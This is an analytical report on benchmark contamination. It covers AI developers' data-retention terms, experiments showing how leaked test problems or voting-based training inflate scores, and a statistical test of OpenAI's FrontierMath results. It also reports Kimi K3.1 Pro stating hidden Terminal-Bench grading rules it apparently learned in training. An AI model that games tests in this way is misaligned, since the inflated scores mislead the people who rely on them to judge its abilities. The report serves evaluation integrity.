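Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest in the February 2026 comparison, with 40.4% on the original questions and 48.2% after the repairs. All seven models are older than GPT-5.4, so the best scores today are probably higher. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. None of the seven had done so on the original questions by February 2026, though flaws in the questions account for much of the shortfall.

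The flaws also limit how high a model can score without having seen the answers. A model that solved every sound question but matched only a fifth of the original answers on the flawed ones would score about 79%. As models approach that score, the exam becomes saturated and differences between them become hard to see. A score well above 79% on the original key would be suspicious, because the easiest way to earn the remaining points is to learn the key's wrong answers.

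The organisers plan to update a version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, with corrections and new questions. The *Nature* article presents it as the set that researchers can move to once models' scores on the original reach the limit set by its errors, and the latest version of Phan and colleagues' paper already credits contributors to it. New questions would help against contamination, since a model cannot have trained on questions written after it was built. But a changing set makes scores from different dates harder to compare. And if the organisers again use commercial models to decide which questions are hard enough, those models' developers will receive the new questions before anyone else can use them as a test.

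## What developers' terms allow them to keep and use

Once a private problem reaches a developer's servers, the contract determines how long the company may keep it, who may read it and whether it may enter training data. Developers make much firmer promises to business customers who use the API than to people who use the consumer apps. Epoch AI has sent FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems through both the API and the apps.

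### The standard API

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI promise not to train models on what paying API customers send them, unless the customer gives permission. OpenAI has promised this since March 2023. xAI now belongs to SpaceX and uses the name SpaceXSI in its enterprise terms of 27 October 2026.

All four companies still store at least some prompts for a time, mainly to look for misuse. The table gives the rules as of late 2026, taken from OpenAI's data guide; Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Data retention practices for Covered Models*; Google's *Abuse monitoring* and its matching page for cloud customers; and SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) and *Enterprise FAQs*.

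| Service | Default storage | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a risk of harm requires it | Staff enforcing OpenAI's usage policies |
| Anthropic API | 30 days for the Fable and Mythos models; unclear for others | For Fable and Mythos, a small group of approved reviewers, for example when a filter has flagged the text |
| Gemini API, paid | 55 days | Authorised employees, when a filter has flagged the text |
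| Gemini through Google Cloud | Up to 90 days, only for prompts under suspicion | Authorised employees |
| SpaceXSI API | Up to 30 days after the session | A limited number of authorised staff, for example when investigating misuse |

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about its other models. It says the company doesn't keep conversations by default, but the settings for business accounts label 30-day storage as "standard".

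Some features create further copies. OpenAI's Responses API, one of the main ways to call its models, stores responses for at least 30 days unless the customer switches this off. OpenAI also keeps data from its hosted evaluation tool until the customer deletes it. A private test set uploaded there would remain on OpenAI's servers until then, along with any reference answers in the same file.

A developer can use test problems to choose between versions of a model without training on them, so the exact wording of its promise about training matters. OpenAI promises not to use API data to "train or improve" its models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contain a similar promise for paid prompts. Choosing a model by its score on customers' prompts is a way of improving it, so both promises seem to rule this out. Google's promise to cloud customers, in *Gemini Enterprise Agent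 Platform and zero data retention*, covers only training and fine-tuning. Anthropic's promise also mentions only training, but its *Commercial Terms of Service* classify prompts as confidential information, which the company may use only to exercise its rights and carry out its duties under the contract. SpaceXSI has a similar clause.

These written promises go further than OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on FrontierMath. The 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI may therefore be better protected on paper than the 28 it shared, at least when OpenAI receives the withheld problems through its API.

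Evaluators can also reach some models through another company's cloud. According to Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for most of its models Anthropic cannot see the prompts that customers send through Amazon's or Google's hosted services. The cloud company receives the problems instead, and Google builds competing models. Google also requires customers who use Anthropic's strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to share the stored prompts and responses with Anthropic.

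### Zero data retention

Zero data retention is a contract setting under which the developer does not store prompts and outputs after answering. OpenAI and Anthropic grant it only to customers they approve. To get it, Google's cloud customers must switch off several features, including a cache that can otherwise hold data for 24 hours. SpaceXSI lets customers choose the setting and has the strictest terms of the four. It promises to delete everything once it has delivered the response, or after an hour at the latest, and to keep no copy even for legal compliance.

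The other companies allow more exceptions. OpenAI may keep encrypted data computed from a prompt on its machines for up to 24 hours so that it can reuse the data if the customer sends the same text again. If Anthropic's filters flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years. Research mathematics is unlikely to set off a misuse filter, but some of the private chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could.

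The setting also doesn't cover features that need storage. If a model runs Python in one of Anthropic's containers, Anthropic may keep the container's data for up to 30 days. An evaluator can avoid this by running the programs on its own machines.

Sculley and colleagues warned that evaluators have to trust a developer not to change its policy. Anthropic changed its policy on 9 June 2026 and began to require 30-day storage for Fable and Mythos, even for customers who already had zero-retention agreements. It argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt. Business customers pushed back, and Anthropic announced an alternative less than three months later (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Eligible organisations can now use these models while keeping the safety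 logs in storage they control. To test Anthropic's best models, other evaluators have to leave their problems with the company for 30 days, unless it authorises an exception.

OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system, in which software looks for misuse across many requests and staff see only a warning signal, not the text. But OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for particular models and customers after written notice.

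A court can also require a developer to keep data for longer. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT and API output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025. Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, so the order covered any tests it ran through OpenAI's standard API over the following weeks.

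### Why outsiders cannot check

An API returns the same response whether or not the server keeps a copy of the problem, so testers can't tell from the response whether it was stored. Google shows cloud customers a banner when zero data retention is active for an OpenAI model, but this only shows that the setting is on. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens stored Fable or Mythos conversations and offers some customers their own access logs. Those logs would help detect staff reading the problems through the approved system, but not a copy that someone had made elsewhere.

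A product can behave very differently from what customers expect. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, the coding assistant of the company now called SpaceXSI, was sending customers' entire code repositories to company storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that in one test the assistant uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company replied that it kept no code from customers with zero data retention, and Elon Musk promised to delete everything uploaded until then. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

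The researcher could discover the uploads because they left the customer's computer, but nobody outside the developer can see what happens to a prompt after it arrives. Answer keys could also leak through such uploads if an evaluator used a similar assistant to write its grading script and kept the reference answers in the same folder.

Zero data retention can make a leak harder to prove. SpaceXSI warns customers that it cannot recover deleted content for an audit or a court case, so an evaluator who suspected a leak would have no stored prompts to request.

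### Access before release

Developers sometimes let evaluators test a model before its public release. Google's training restriction covers pre-release models on its cloud platform, and Anthropic's covers its beta services. SpaceXSI's promise not to train leaves out beta products, because it applies to what customers send through "the Services", and SpaceXSI defines beta products as not part of the Services. Its confidentiality clause would probably still protect private problems, especially if the evaluator had marked them as confidential.

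Pre-release terms can also limit what an evaluator may do with the results. Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers to disclose the output of some preview products to a third party. Epoch often shows a model's solution to the mathematician who wrote the problem, which these terms would prohibit for those products. A negotiated agreement can replace any of these standard terms, and outsiders rarely see such agreements.

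### Tier 4 in the consumer apps

In October 2025, Epoch AI used web apps to test three models that had no API: GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. All three use unusually large amounts of computing power.

Epoch AI later tested GPT-5.2 Pro manually on the ChatGPT website because its software kept timing out when using the API, and it was still working on the fault. Together with the two runs of GPT-5 Pro, this means that OpenAI has received the 20 withheld problem statements at least three times, twice through ChatGPT.

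Consumer terms are generally looser than API terms. Anthropic's are an example, although Epoch did not use Claude in these runs. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes a clause that lets the company train on conversations unless the user opts out. BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?* reports that Anthropic keeps conversations for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. *Does Grok train on your data?*, from the same site, reports that Grok conversations stay on the company's servers until the user asks to delete them. Terms.Law notes that ChatGPT also has a setting that controls training.

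Epoch's posts on these runs don't mention the type of account or the data settings. If the ChatGPT account allowed training, OpenAI could have trained on the 20 withheld problems without breaking its terms. If Epoch had switched training off or used a business account, the problems would have been much better protected. Epoch could largely settle this by publishing the settings.

Opting out may not keep a problem out of training if the tester rates the responses. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes allows Anthropic to train on material when a user gives feedback about it, even if that user has opted out. A tester who clicked "thumbs up" on each correct solution would give the developer permission to train on the problem and would also reveal which solutions were correct.

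### What search queries give away

When a model searches the web, its queries can include parts of a problem and go to a company that has no contract with the evaluator. OpenAI warns that outside services apply their own storage rules to the data they receive, and Anthropic's zero-retention agreements don't cover such services. Recent versions of Anthropic's search tool are also excluded by default from zero data retention at Anthropic itself, because they run code to filter the results. Customers can switch this filtering off.

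When a customer connects Gemini to Google Search, Google runs both the model and the search. It keeps the queries and any context the customer supplies for up to three days, without linking them to the customer. Customers can't turn this storage off, so Google recommends a separate search product to those who need zero data retention. Under its earlier rules, described in *Vertex AI and zero data retention* in April 2026, Google stored this data for 30 days and also stored the model's output.

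How much of a problem a search reveals depends on the query. In the matrix problem described earlier, a model might look up the dimensions of the irreducible representations of S₅, which would reveal almost nothing because mathematics students look up the same thing. A query that repeated the multiplication rules word for word would reveal most of the problem. Even then, the search company would not know that the text came from FrontierMath, whereas the developer could recognise Epoch's standard prompt, so search is the smaller risk. Switching search off would remove that risk, but the evaluator would then be testing a weaker system than the one people use.

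### Accidents, permitted use and deliberate breach

A developer could train on private problems by accident, for example if an engineer collected data from the wrong set of logs. A promise not to train doesn't prevent such a mistake. Short storage periods help more, because engineers can't collect deleted logs. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) warn that even contracts and systems without logs could fail to stop accidental leaks into training data. Many of them work at Google, so they are writing partly about their own employer's kind of system, but they are also proposing a hardware alternative. Outsiders have little chance of noticing an accident. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades developers on openness, gave xAI no points in its *xAI Transparency Report* for disclosure of which user data it trains on.

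Customers can also permit training without much thought. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, customers who let Google train on their prompts can get up to 50% off some Gemini models. A FrontierMath attempt can use a million tokens, so an evaluator with a small budget might be tempted to accept. Anthropic has a similar opt-in programme for developers. The terms describe these choices openly, and an evaluator can protect itself by checking its settings before every test.

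A developer that deliberately used the problems in ways its terms forbid would be in breach of contract, but the penalties may be small. Anthropic limits its liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses. For beta services, the limit is $1,000 or those fees, whichever is lower. At the rates in Epoch's job postings, replacing the 285 private problems in Tiers 1–3 would cost between $85,500 and $285,000. An evaluator that used free computing credits from the developer might have paid no fees and could recover almost nothing.

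SpaceXSI's cap doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality, so an evaluator could claim more than that. But the evaluator must begin the claim within two years and a day of the breach, even if they didn't know about it, so it would be too late to claim for contamination discovered after three years.

### Reasons to trust the contracts anyway

A developer that broke its promises would lose more than the legal penalties. Those promises also protect banks, hospitals and software companies, whose business is worth far more than a high score on FrontierMath. Many of these customers would leave if they learned that the developer had trained on prompts after promising not to. Anthropic's retreat on data storage shows that developers respond to this pressure, but Anthropic had announced that policy, so customers knew what to object to. A secret breach would bring no such pressure until someone exposed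 it.

Developers also need tests that their models haven't trained on, which gives them another reason not to train on the problems. This applies to OpenAI's copy of FrontierMath, for example. But a developer could still use scores on the test to choose between versions of a model.

Trask and colleagues grant that contracts and systems without logs "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Their testimony is useful because they are close to the practice, but it can't account for leaks that nobody noticed. Deliberate training on API prompts still seems unlikely, because a developer would be risking all its business with companies to gain a few points on a benchmark. This argument is weaker for the Tier 4 problems that Epoch entered into consumer apps, because training on those may not have broken any promise.

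## Experiments on what leaked problems do to scores

A developer could use private problems from its servers to raise its score in three ways. It could train a model on the problems and their answers. If it had only the problem statements, it could train on answers that its own models produced. It could also use the problems only to choose between versions of a model, without training on them. Researchers have measured the effects of both kinds of training, mostly with small models and public tests. The effect of choosing between versions follows from basic statistics.

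### A formula for the gain from training

Suppose a model would solve a share s of a test's problems if none had leaked, and that a share c of them has leaked. Let m be the probability that the model, after training, solves a leaked problem it would otherwise have failed. Its score becomes

s + c × m × (1 − s).

With s = 0.40, the whole test leaked (c = 1) and m = 0.3, the score is 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.58, which is 18 percentage points too high. If half the problems had leaked, the score would be 0.49. The same leak raises a stronger model's score less, because a stronger model fails fewer problems without the leak. At s = 0.80, a complete leak with m = 0.3 adds 6 points.

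The formula assumes that the leaked problems are as hard as the rest and that training on them doesn't improve the model on anything else. For OpenAI and Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath v1, c is 82%, because the company holds 237 of the 290 private solutions. Outsiders don't know m, which is zero if OpenAI has kept its promise not to train on the problems. The experiments suggest how large m could be if a developer trained on leaked problems.

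### Training on problems with their answers

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained language models from scratch on web text to which they had added copies of MATH, a public benchmark of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and the size of the models from 34 million to 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they could attribute differences in score to the leak.

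Up to ten copies barely changed the scores, but about 100 copies raised them to nearly the maximum, so m went from almost 0 to almost 1. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of its training text. Larger models also gained more from the same number of copies, judging by how well they predicted the solution text.

The researchers then reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers. Scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test, so the gain came from memorising the text. But these models could solve almost none of the problems without a leak, and a model with no mathematical ability can't learn much from a worked solution except its wording. A much larger model might learn the method and apply it to new numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't capture how memory and reasoning would interact in large models.

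Further training on new text reduced the score gain from leaked problems, and the larger models tested lost that gain sooner. So a single file of private problems among the trillions of words in a large model's first stage of training would probably add little to its score.

Long memorised solutions were also harder to reproduce than short ones. Models usually choose each next word with some randomness, and one wrong word can make the rest of the solution wrong. With 316 copies in the training data, increasing the randomness cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. This makes leaks a greater problem for FrontierMath, where a model only needs to memorise a short final answer.

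Far fewer copies are enough to raise scores in fine-tuning, the later training on a small set of selected examples. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks gave 53.3%, which corresponds to m ≈ 0.19. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, but didn't rise on another competition. The test questions made up about 27% of the examples in the contaminated run, which helps explain why three copies had such an effect.

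The same model reached 61.2% after fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples. Honest training can therefore produce a larger rise than a leak.

### Leaks in models already released

Other researchers look for leaks that have already happened. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software-engineering benchmarks with the training data of StarCoder, a family of coding models whose developers published that data. A program flagged 6,643 possible duplicates, and eight annotators checked them by hand. Most benchmarks had leaked very little, and the average was 4.8% for Python benchmarks and lower for those in Java and C/C++. But the data contained 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of bug-fixing, and all of QuixBugs, a small benchmark.

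On APPS, a set of programming problems, StarCoder-7B's success rate was 4.9 times as high on leaked problems as on the others. Since 10.8% of APPS had leaked, this would put the overall score about 42% above the score on unleaked problems alone. The problems that people copy most often could also be easier, which may explain some of the difference. The MATH experiment doesn't have this weakness, since the researchers decided what leaked.

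Outsiders can't search the training data of most models, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for leaks by checking whether models could recite test questions. The researchers gave four base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. Some models wrote out the next questions of the test, in order, with the correct answers, and one copied a typing error from the original. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any answer options and the reference answer.

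ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a public set of 164 programming problems. It also reproduced 80.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but none of the 500 harder problems in MATH-500. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong:

| Base model | HumanEval problems reproduced | Average score | Average with leaked questions counted as wrong |
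|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2% | 68.6% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9% | 78.6% |

ERNIE loses 16.6 points and falls from first place to last. This drop doesn't measure how much the leak inflated its score, because the model could probably have solved many of the leaked questions without having seen them. On average, about 17.6% of each benchmark had leaked, and the model scored about 83% on the remaining questions. If it would have done equally well on the leaked ones, the leak added only about 2 points, and ERNIE would still be first. If it would have solved just half of them, its average would be about 77%, below the other three models' original scores. The true inflation could also be higher, since a model may have memorised questions that it didn't recite.

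Reciting a test problem is much stronger evidence of a leak than a high score, but testing for recitation requires a base model and control over when the model stops writing. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't offer outsiders either of these for their strongest models. Epoch AI could use this test to look for FrontierMath problems only in open models, whose developers have mostly had less access to the problems than OpenAI has.

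### The grading rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalled

The same study covers a leak that seems to have happened later in training. Terminal-Bench tests whether AI agents can complete practical tasks on a computer's command line. Each task comes with instructions and with tests the agent can't see, which check its work. In early November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer (not the Schaeffer of the MATH experiment) and Tilman Räuker reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests. It did this in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the investigators changed a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 Pro still followed the original rule.

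*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the investigation on Terminal-Bench 4.0. While solving the tasks normally, K3.1 Pro stated at least one apparent hidden rule in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3. When the researchers steered the models into listing their instructions, K3.1 Pro did so in 34 of 66 tasks and K3 in 6. One task was to write a four-part harmonisation in the style of Bach, with no limits given on how high or low each voice could go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges used in the hidden tests. Four correct ranges are hard to explain by luck, although harmony textbooks give similar ones. An AI judge counted the cases, so some may be errors or lucky guesses.

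These rules were hidden from the agent but publicly available. The Terminal-Bench site gives a command that anyone can use to download and run version 4.0, and grading a run requires the tests. *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper on version 2.0, reports that the tasks, solutions and tests for that version were also published. As Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* notes, the site includes a canary string, a distinctive marker used to request that developers leave the data out of training. Moonshot could have obtained the tests without any leak from an evaluator, so this case is not evidence that prompts sent through an API end up in training.

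*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further training. K3 showed little sign of knowing the rules, so K3.1 Pro probably learned them during that further training. The training data could have included the test files, or the model could have practised the tasks with the tests as a grader until it learned what earned a reward. A leak of private problems would be most dangerous at this same stage, because a few hundred examples can make a large difference there.

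The researchers also compared scores on 89 familiar coding tasks with scores on altered versions of them. K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and a DeepSeek model from 75.8% to 62.5%. Memorisation would explain these drops, but so would the altered versions being harder, and the two models, which come from different companies, fell by similar amounts.

### Training on statements alone

After an API test, a developer has the problem statements but not the reference answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *TTRL* that a model can improve on test questions by training on them without the answers, so keeping the answers secret may not be enough protection.

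Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, replaces the reference answer with a vote. The model attempts a question 64 times, and its most frequent final answer is treated as correct. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it matches that answer and 0 otherwise. After a round of reinforcement learning on these rewards, the process repeats with a new vote. Zuo and colleagues ran the method on eight graphics processors. One of their tests, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a test as small as FrontierMath's Tier 4 is large enough for the method.

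The table gives some of their results, with the value of m that each would imply if the whole gain were inflation.

| Model | Test | Before | After | Implied m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA (science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | No gain |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | AIME 2024 | 51.7% | 69.2% | 0.36 |
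| LLaMA-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 | 4.6% | 10.0% | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Nemo | AIME 2024 | 0.8% | 0% | No gain |

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the true answers, and it did only slightly better than with the votes. This suggests that withholding the answers gives very little protection for problems that a model can often solve.

After training on one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also did better on the others, so some of the improvement was real. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to finish within the token limit, which was 3,072 for most models. On even the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller Qwen model used an average of 2,339 tokens before training and 624 after, so many of its earlier attempts had probably been cut off. This matters less for DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, whose limit was about ten times as high and which still gained 17.5 points. But the values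 of m in the table are upper limits on the inflation, because they also include gains that carry over to new problems.

### Problems the model rarely solves

FrontierMath is far harder than these tests, and the method works less well on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five difficulty levels and trained a small Qwen model on each level separately. The model gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. On AIME 2024, four models that started below 2% gained at most 2.5 points, and Mistral-Nemo fell from a low score to zero.

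Training can work even when the vote is often wrong. At the start of one AIME run, the vote picked the correct answer to only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong attempts were scattered over many answers, so even when the provisional key was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly earned nothing. But when the key is wrong, a correct attempt also earns nothing, so the model learns what to avoid without learning the solution.

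FrontierMath's long numerical answers could make it easier to identify the correct answer by voting among a model's attempts. If every wrong attempt gave a different number, the correct answer would win as soon as it appeared twice. A model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts would get at least two right out of 64 about 84% of the time. With a success rate of 1%, the chance drops to 13%, and if the model never solves the problem, voting doesn't help.

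In practice, wrong attempts often give the same answer. If 10% of attempts make the same tempting mistake and 5% are correct, the mistake usually wins the vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how training then rewards the popular wrong answer, which becomes more common with each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that the correct answer to a complex problem is often not the most common one.

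Later work tries to keep bad votes out of the training. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting an answer only when agreement is strong, since a weak majority mostly adds noise. The tool-verification method checks attempts with outside tools, such as a program. That could work for some FrontierMath problems. In the matrix example, a developer could test the proposed formula on very small matrices, where a computer can count the possibilities directly. But *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) still treats it as an open question when these votes can be trusted, and refers to runs in which training collapsed.

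An API leak of problem statements alone therefore matters mainly for problems that a developer's models sometimes solve. Scores are also most likely to rise next on these problems. For m to reach 0.3, the vote would have to become correct at some point during training on at least 30% of the problems that the model would otherwise have failed. That seems plausible for much of Tiers 1–3 with current models, but much less plausible for the hardest problems in Tier 4.

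This kind of training is harder to do by accident than training on a file of solutions, because someone has to set up the attempts, the vote and the rewards. A company could still do it by accident if it routinely trained this way on stored prompts and didn't notice that they included a private test, though that would break the promises OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI make to API customers.

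### Choosing the best of many versions

Announcing only the best of several equally good versions also inflates a score, as in the earlier example with ten versions of a model. The expected gain is the standard error of the score, √(p × (1 − p) / n) for a true success rate p on n problems, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the number of versions. For p = 0.40 and the 48 private problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath v1, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points, which gives these gains:

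| Versions tested | Factor | Expected gain at p = 0.40, n = 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 14 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18 points |

A hundred versions would inflate the score about as much as a complete leak with m = 0.3. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, a test four times as long would halve these gains.

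The gains are smaller when the versions solve and fail the same problems, as real ones tend to. Suppose every version is certain to solve ten of the 48 problems, has an even chance on each of another 20 and always fails the other 18. The expected score is then about 42%, and scores vary only because of the 20 uncertain problems. The standard error falls to 4.7 points, and the gain from ten versions falls to about 7 points.

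Developers do test many versions of a model. Trask and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues (2025), who found that one leading company had tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. The 14 points in the table don't apply to Chatbot Arena, because it collects far more votes than Tier 4 has problems. Some of the 27 versions were presumably better than others, and picking a better model is an ordinary part of development, so only the part of the top scorer's lead that came from luck is inflation.

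OpenAI can run such comparisons in-house on most of FrontierMath. Other developers would have to rely on Epoch's published scores or use their own models' most common answers as a rough answer key. A recitation test also can't detect selection, because the model has never trained on the problems. The score inflation would disappear on new problems of the same difficulty.

### From public tests to private ones

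Nearly all this evidence comes from public tests. The experiments show that training on test problems can raise a score by tens of points, and that the developer doesn't always need the answers. They can't show how often private problems end up in training data. Public problems end up there easily, and Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. But a private problem has no copies on the internet for a developer to collect by mistake.

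None of these contamination studies traces a leak to an API test. Zhou and colleagues attribute the high leakage in some coding benchmarks to benchmark files copied directly into the training data and to shared code repositories. Trask and colleagues warn only that leaks through API tests could happen. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because the companies that receive FrontierMath's problems through their APIs keep their training data secret. Zhou and colleagues could find leaks in StarCoder because its training data is public.

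## Comparing scores on problems OpenAI holds and problems it does not

The experiments with leaked problems show how far a leak could raise a score, but none of them used FrontierMath. Epoch AI can test FrontierMath more directly, because OpenAI has the solutions to most of its problems but not all. If OpenAI's models do much better on the problems whose solutions it has, those solutions may have helped them. This is a natural experiment, because the problems are already split into two groups and nobody has to leak any on purpose.

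### The split scores

Epoch has published split results for three OpenAI models, all on v1 of the dataset. In the table, "shared" problems are those whose solutions Epoch gave to OpenAI. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would divide the solved problems at least this unevenly.

| Model and test | Shared problems solved | Held-out problems solved | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
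| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | −14 points | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −32 points | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | −30 points | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | +10 points | 0.2 |

The GPT-5 Pro row counts every problem that the model solved in at least one of two runs. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in its grader and credited GPT-5 Pro with another Tier 4 problem, but did not say which group the problem belonged to. Whichever group it was, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

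Only the last row shows the pattern that a leak would produce. Epoch AI describes that gap as not statistically significant, which is correct, but the comparison could easily miss a real effect. With about half the problems solved, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/237 + 1/53)) ≈ 7.6 percentage points.

The observed gap, 10.4 points before rounding, is 1.4 standard errors. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to 25 points in favour of the shared ones. The true gap would have to be about 21 points, or 2.8 standard errors, to give an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level.

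Suppose OpenAI had trained GPT-5.4 Pro on the shared solutions, and the training had worked as well as training on three copies of the benchmark did for the small Qwen model, where m was about 0.19. Given a score of 42% on the held-out problems, the gap would be 0.19 × 0.58, or 11 points. Epoch found almost exactly that gap, but the comparison would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting it. If access caused the whole gap, GPT-5.4 Pro would have scored about 42% on Tiers 1–3 without it, instead of 50%.

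Most of the uncertainty comes from the small held-out group. But even if Epoch had withheld half of the 290 solutions, the comparison would reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. Detecting a 10-point gap would take nearly 800 problems.

### The reversed gap in Tier 4

All three models did worse on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI holds. The p-values for these rows come from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 problems. If the two groups were equally hard and access made no difference, those 18 would be a random draw from the 48, and the chance that exactly k of them were held-out problems would be

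C(20, k) × C(28, 18 − k) / C(48, 18),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. On average 7.5 of the 18 would be held-out problems. The chance of 11 or more is 3.5%. Adding the equally unlikely results in the other direction, four or fewer, gives 6.8%.

The same test gives 2.7% for GPT-5.2 Pro, which would normally count as significant. But the three rows together aren't much stronger evidence than one of them, because related models attempted the same 48 problems.

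Having the solutions is unlikely to make a model worse at a problem. The likelier explanations are luck and a difference between the groups. The shared problems may be harder, or more of them may have had wrong answers in the key. The combined results of all developers' models fit such a difference. By the time of GPT-5.4 Pro's run, these models had together solved 20 of the 48 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of those, so the other models added at most two. Together, the models had therefore solved at most nine of the 28 shared problems and at least 11 of the 20 held-out ones.

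A difference in difficulty could hide the effect of a leak. GPT-5.4 Pro solved seven shared problems, and the table would look the same if it had solved three of them only because it was trained on the solutions. Epoch AI was right to find no sign of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results, but a comparison between unequal groups of this size can't rule it out. In Tier 4 the standard error is about 14 points, so even if the groups were equally hard, only a gap of about 40 points would show up reliably.

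Tiers 1–3 have a similar weakness, because Epoch withheld solutions only for problems in the last batch. The dataset grew from 180 problems in November 2024 to 300 by the end of February 2025, so the last batch had at most 120. Comparing the 53 held-out problems with the others in that batch, about 67 at most, would avoid any difference between old and new problems, but the smallest detectable gap would rise to about 26 points because there would be fewer problems to compare.

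### What the gap leaves out

On Tiers 1–3, the comparison tests only whether OpenAI gained from having the solutions, because OpenAI holds every problem statement. It has also used the statements of the held-out problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) includes data from 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent on the whole private set, which OpenAI carried out and Epoch graded. It also uses 32 runs of GPT-5, which left 32 attempts at each problem on OpenAI's servers. If OpenAI had trained on the statements, using its models' most common answers as the answer key, scores could have risen equally on the held-out problems and the others, leaving the gap at zero.

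In Tier 4, OpenAI still received the withheld problem statements during testing, so the comparison is between problems it received in full by contract and problems it received as prompts, without answers.

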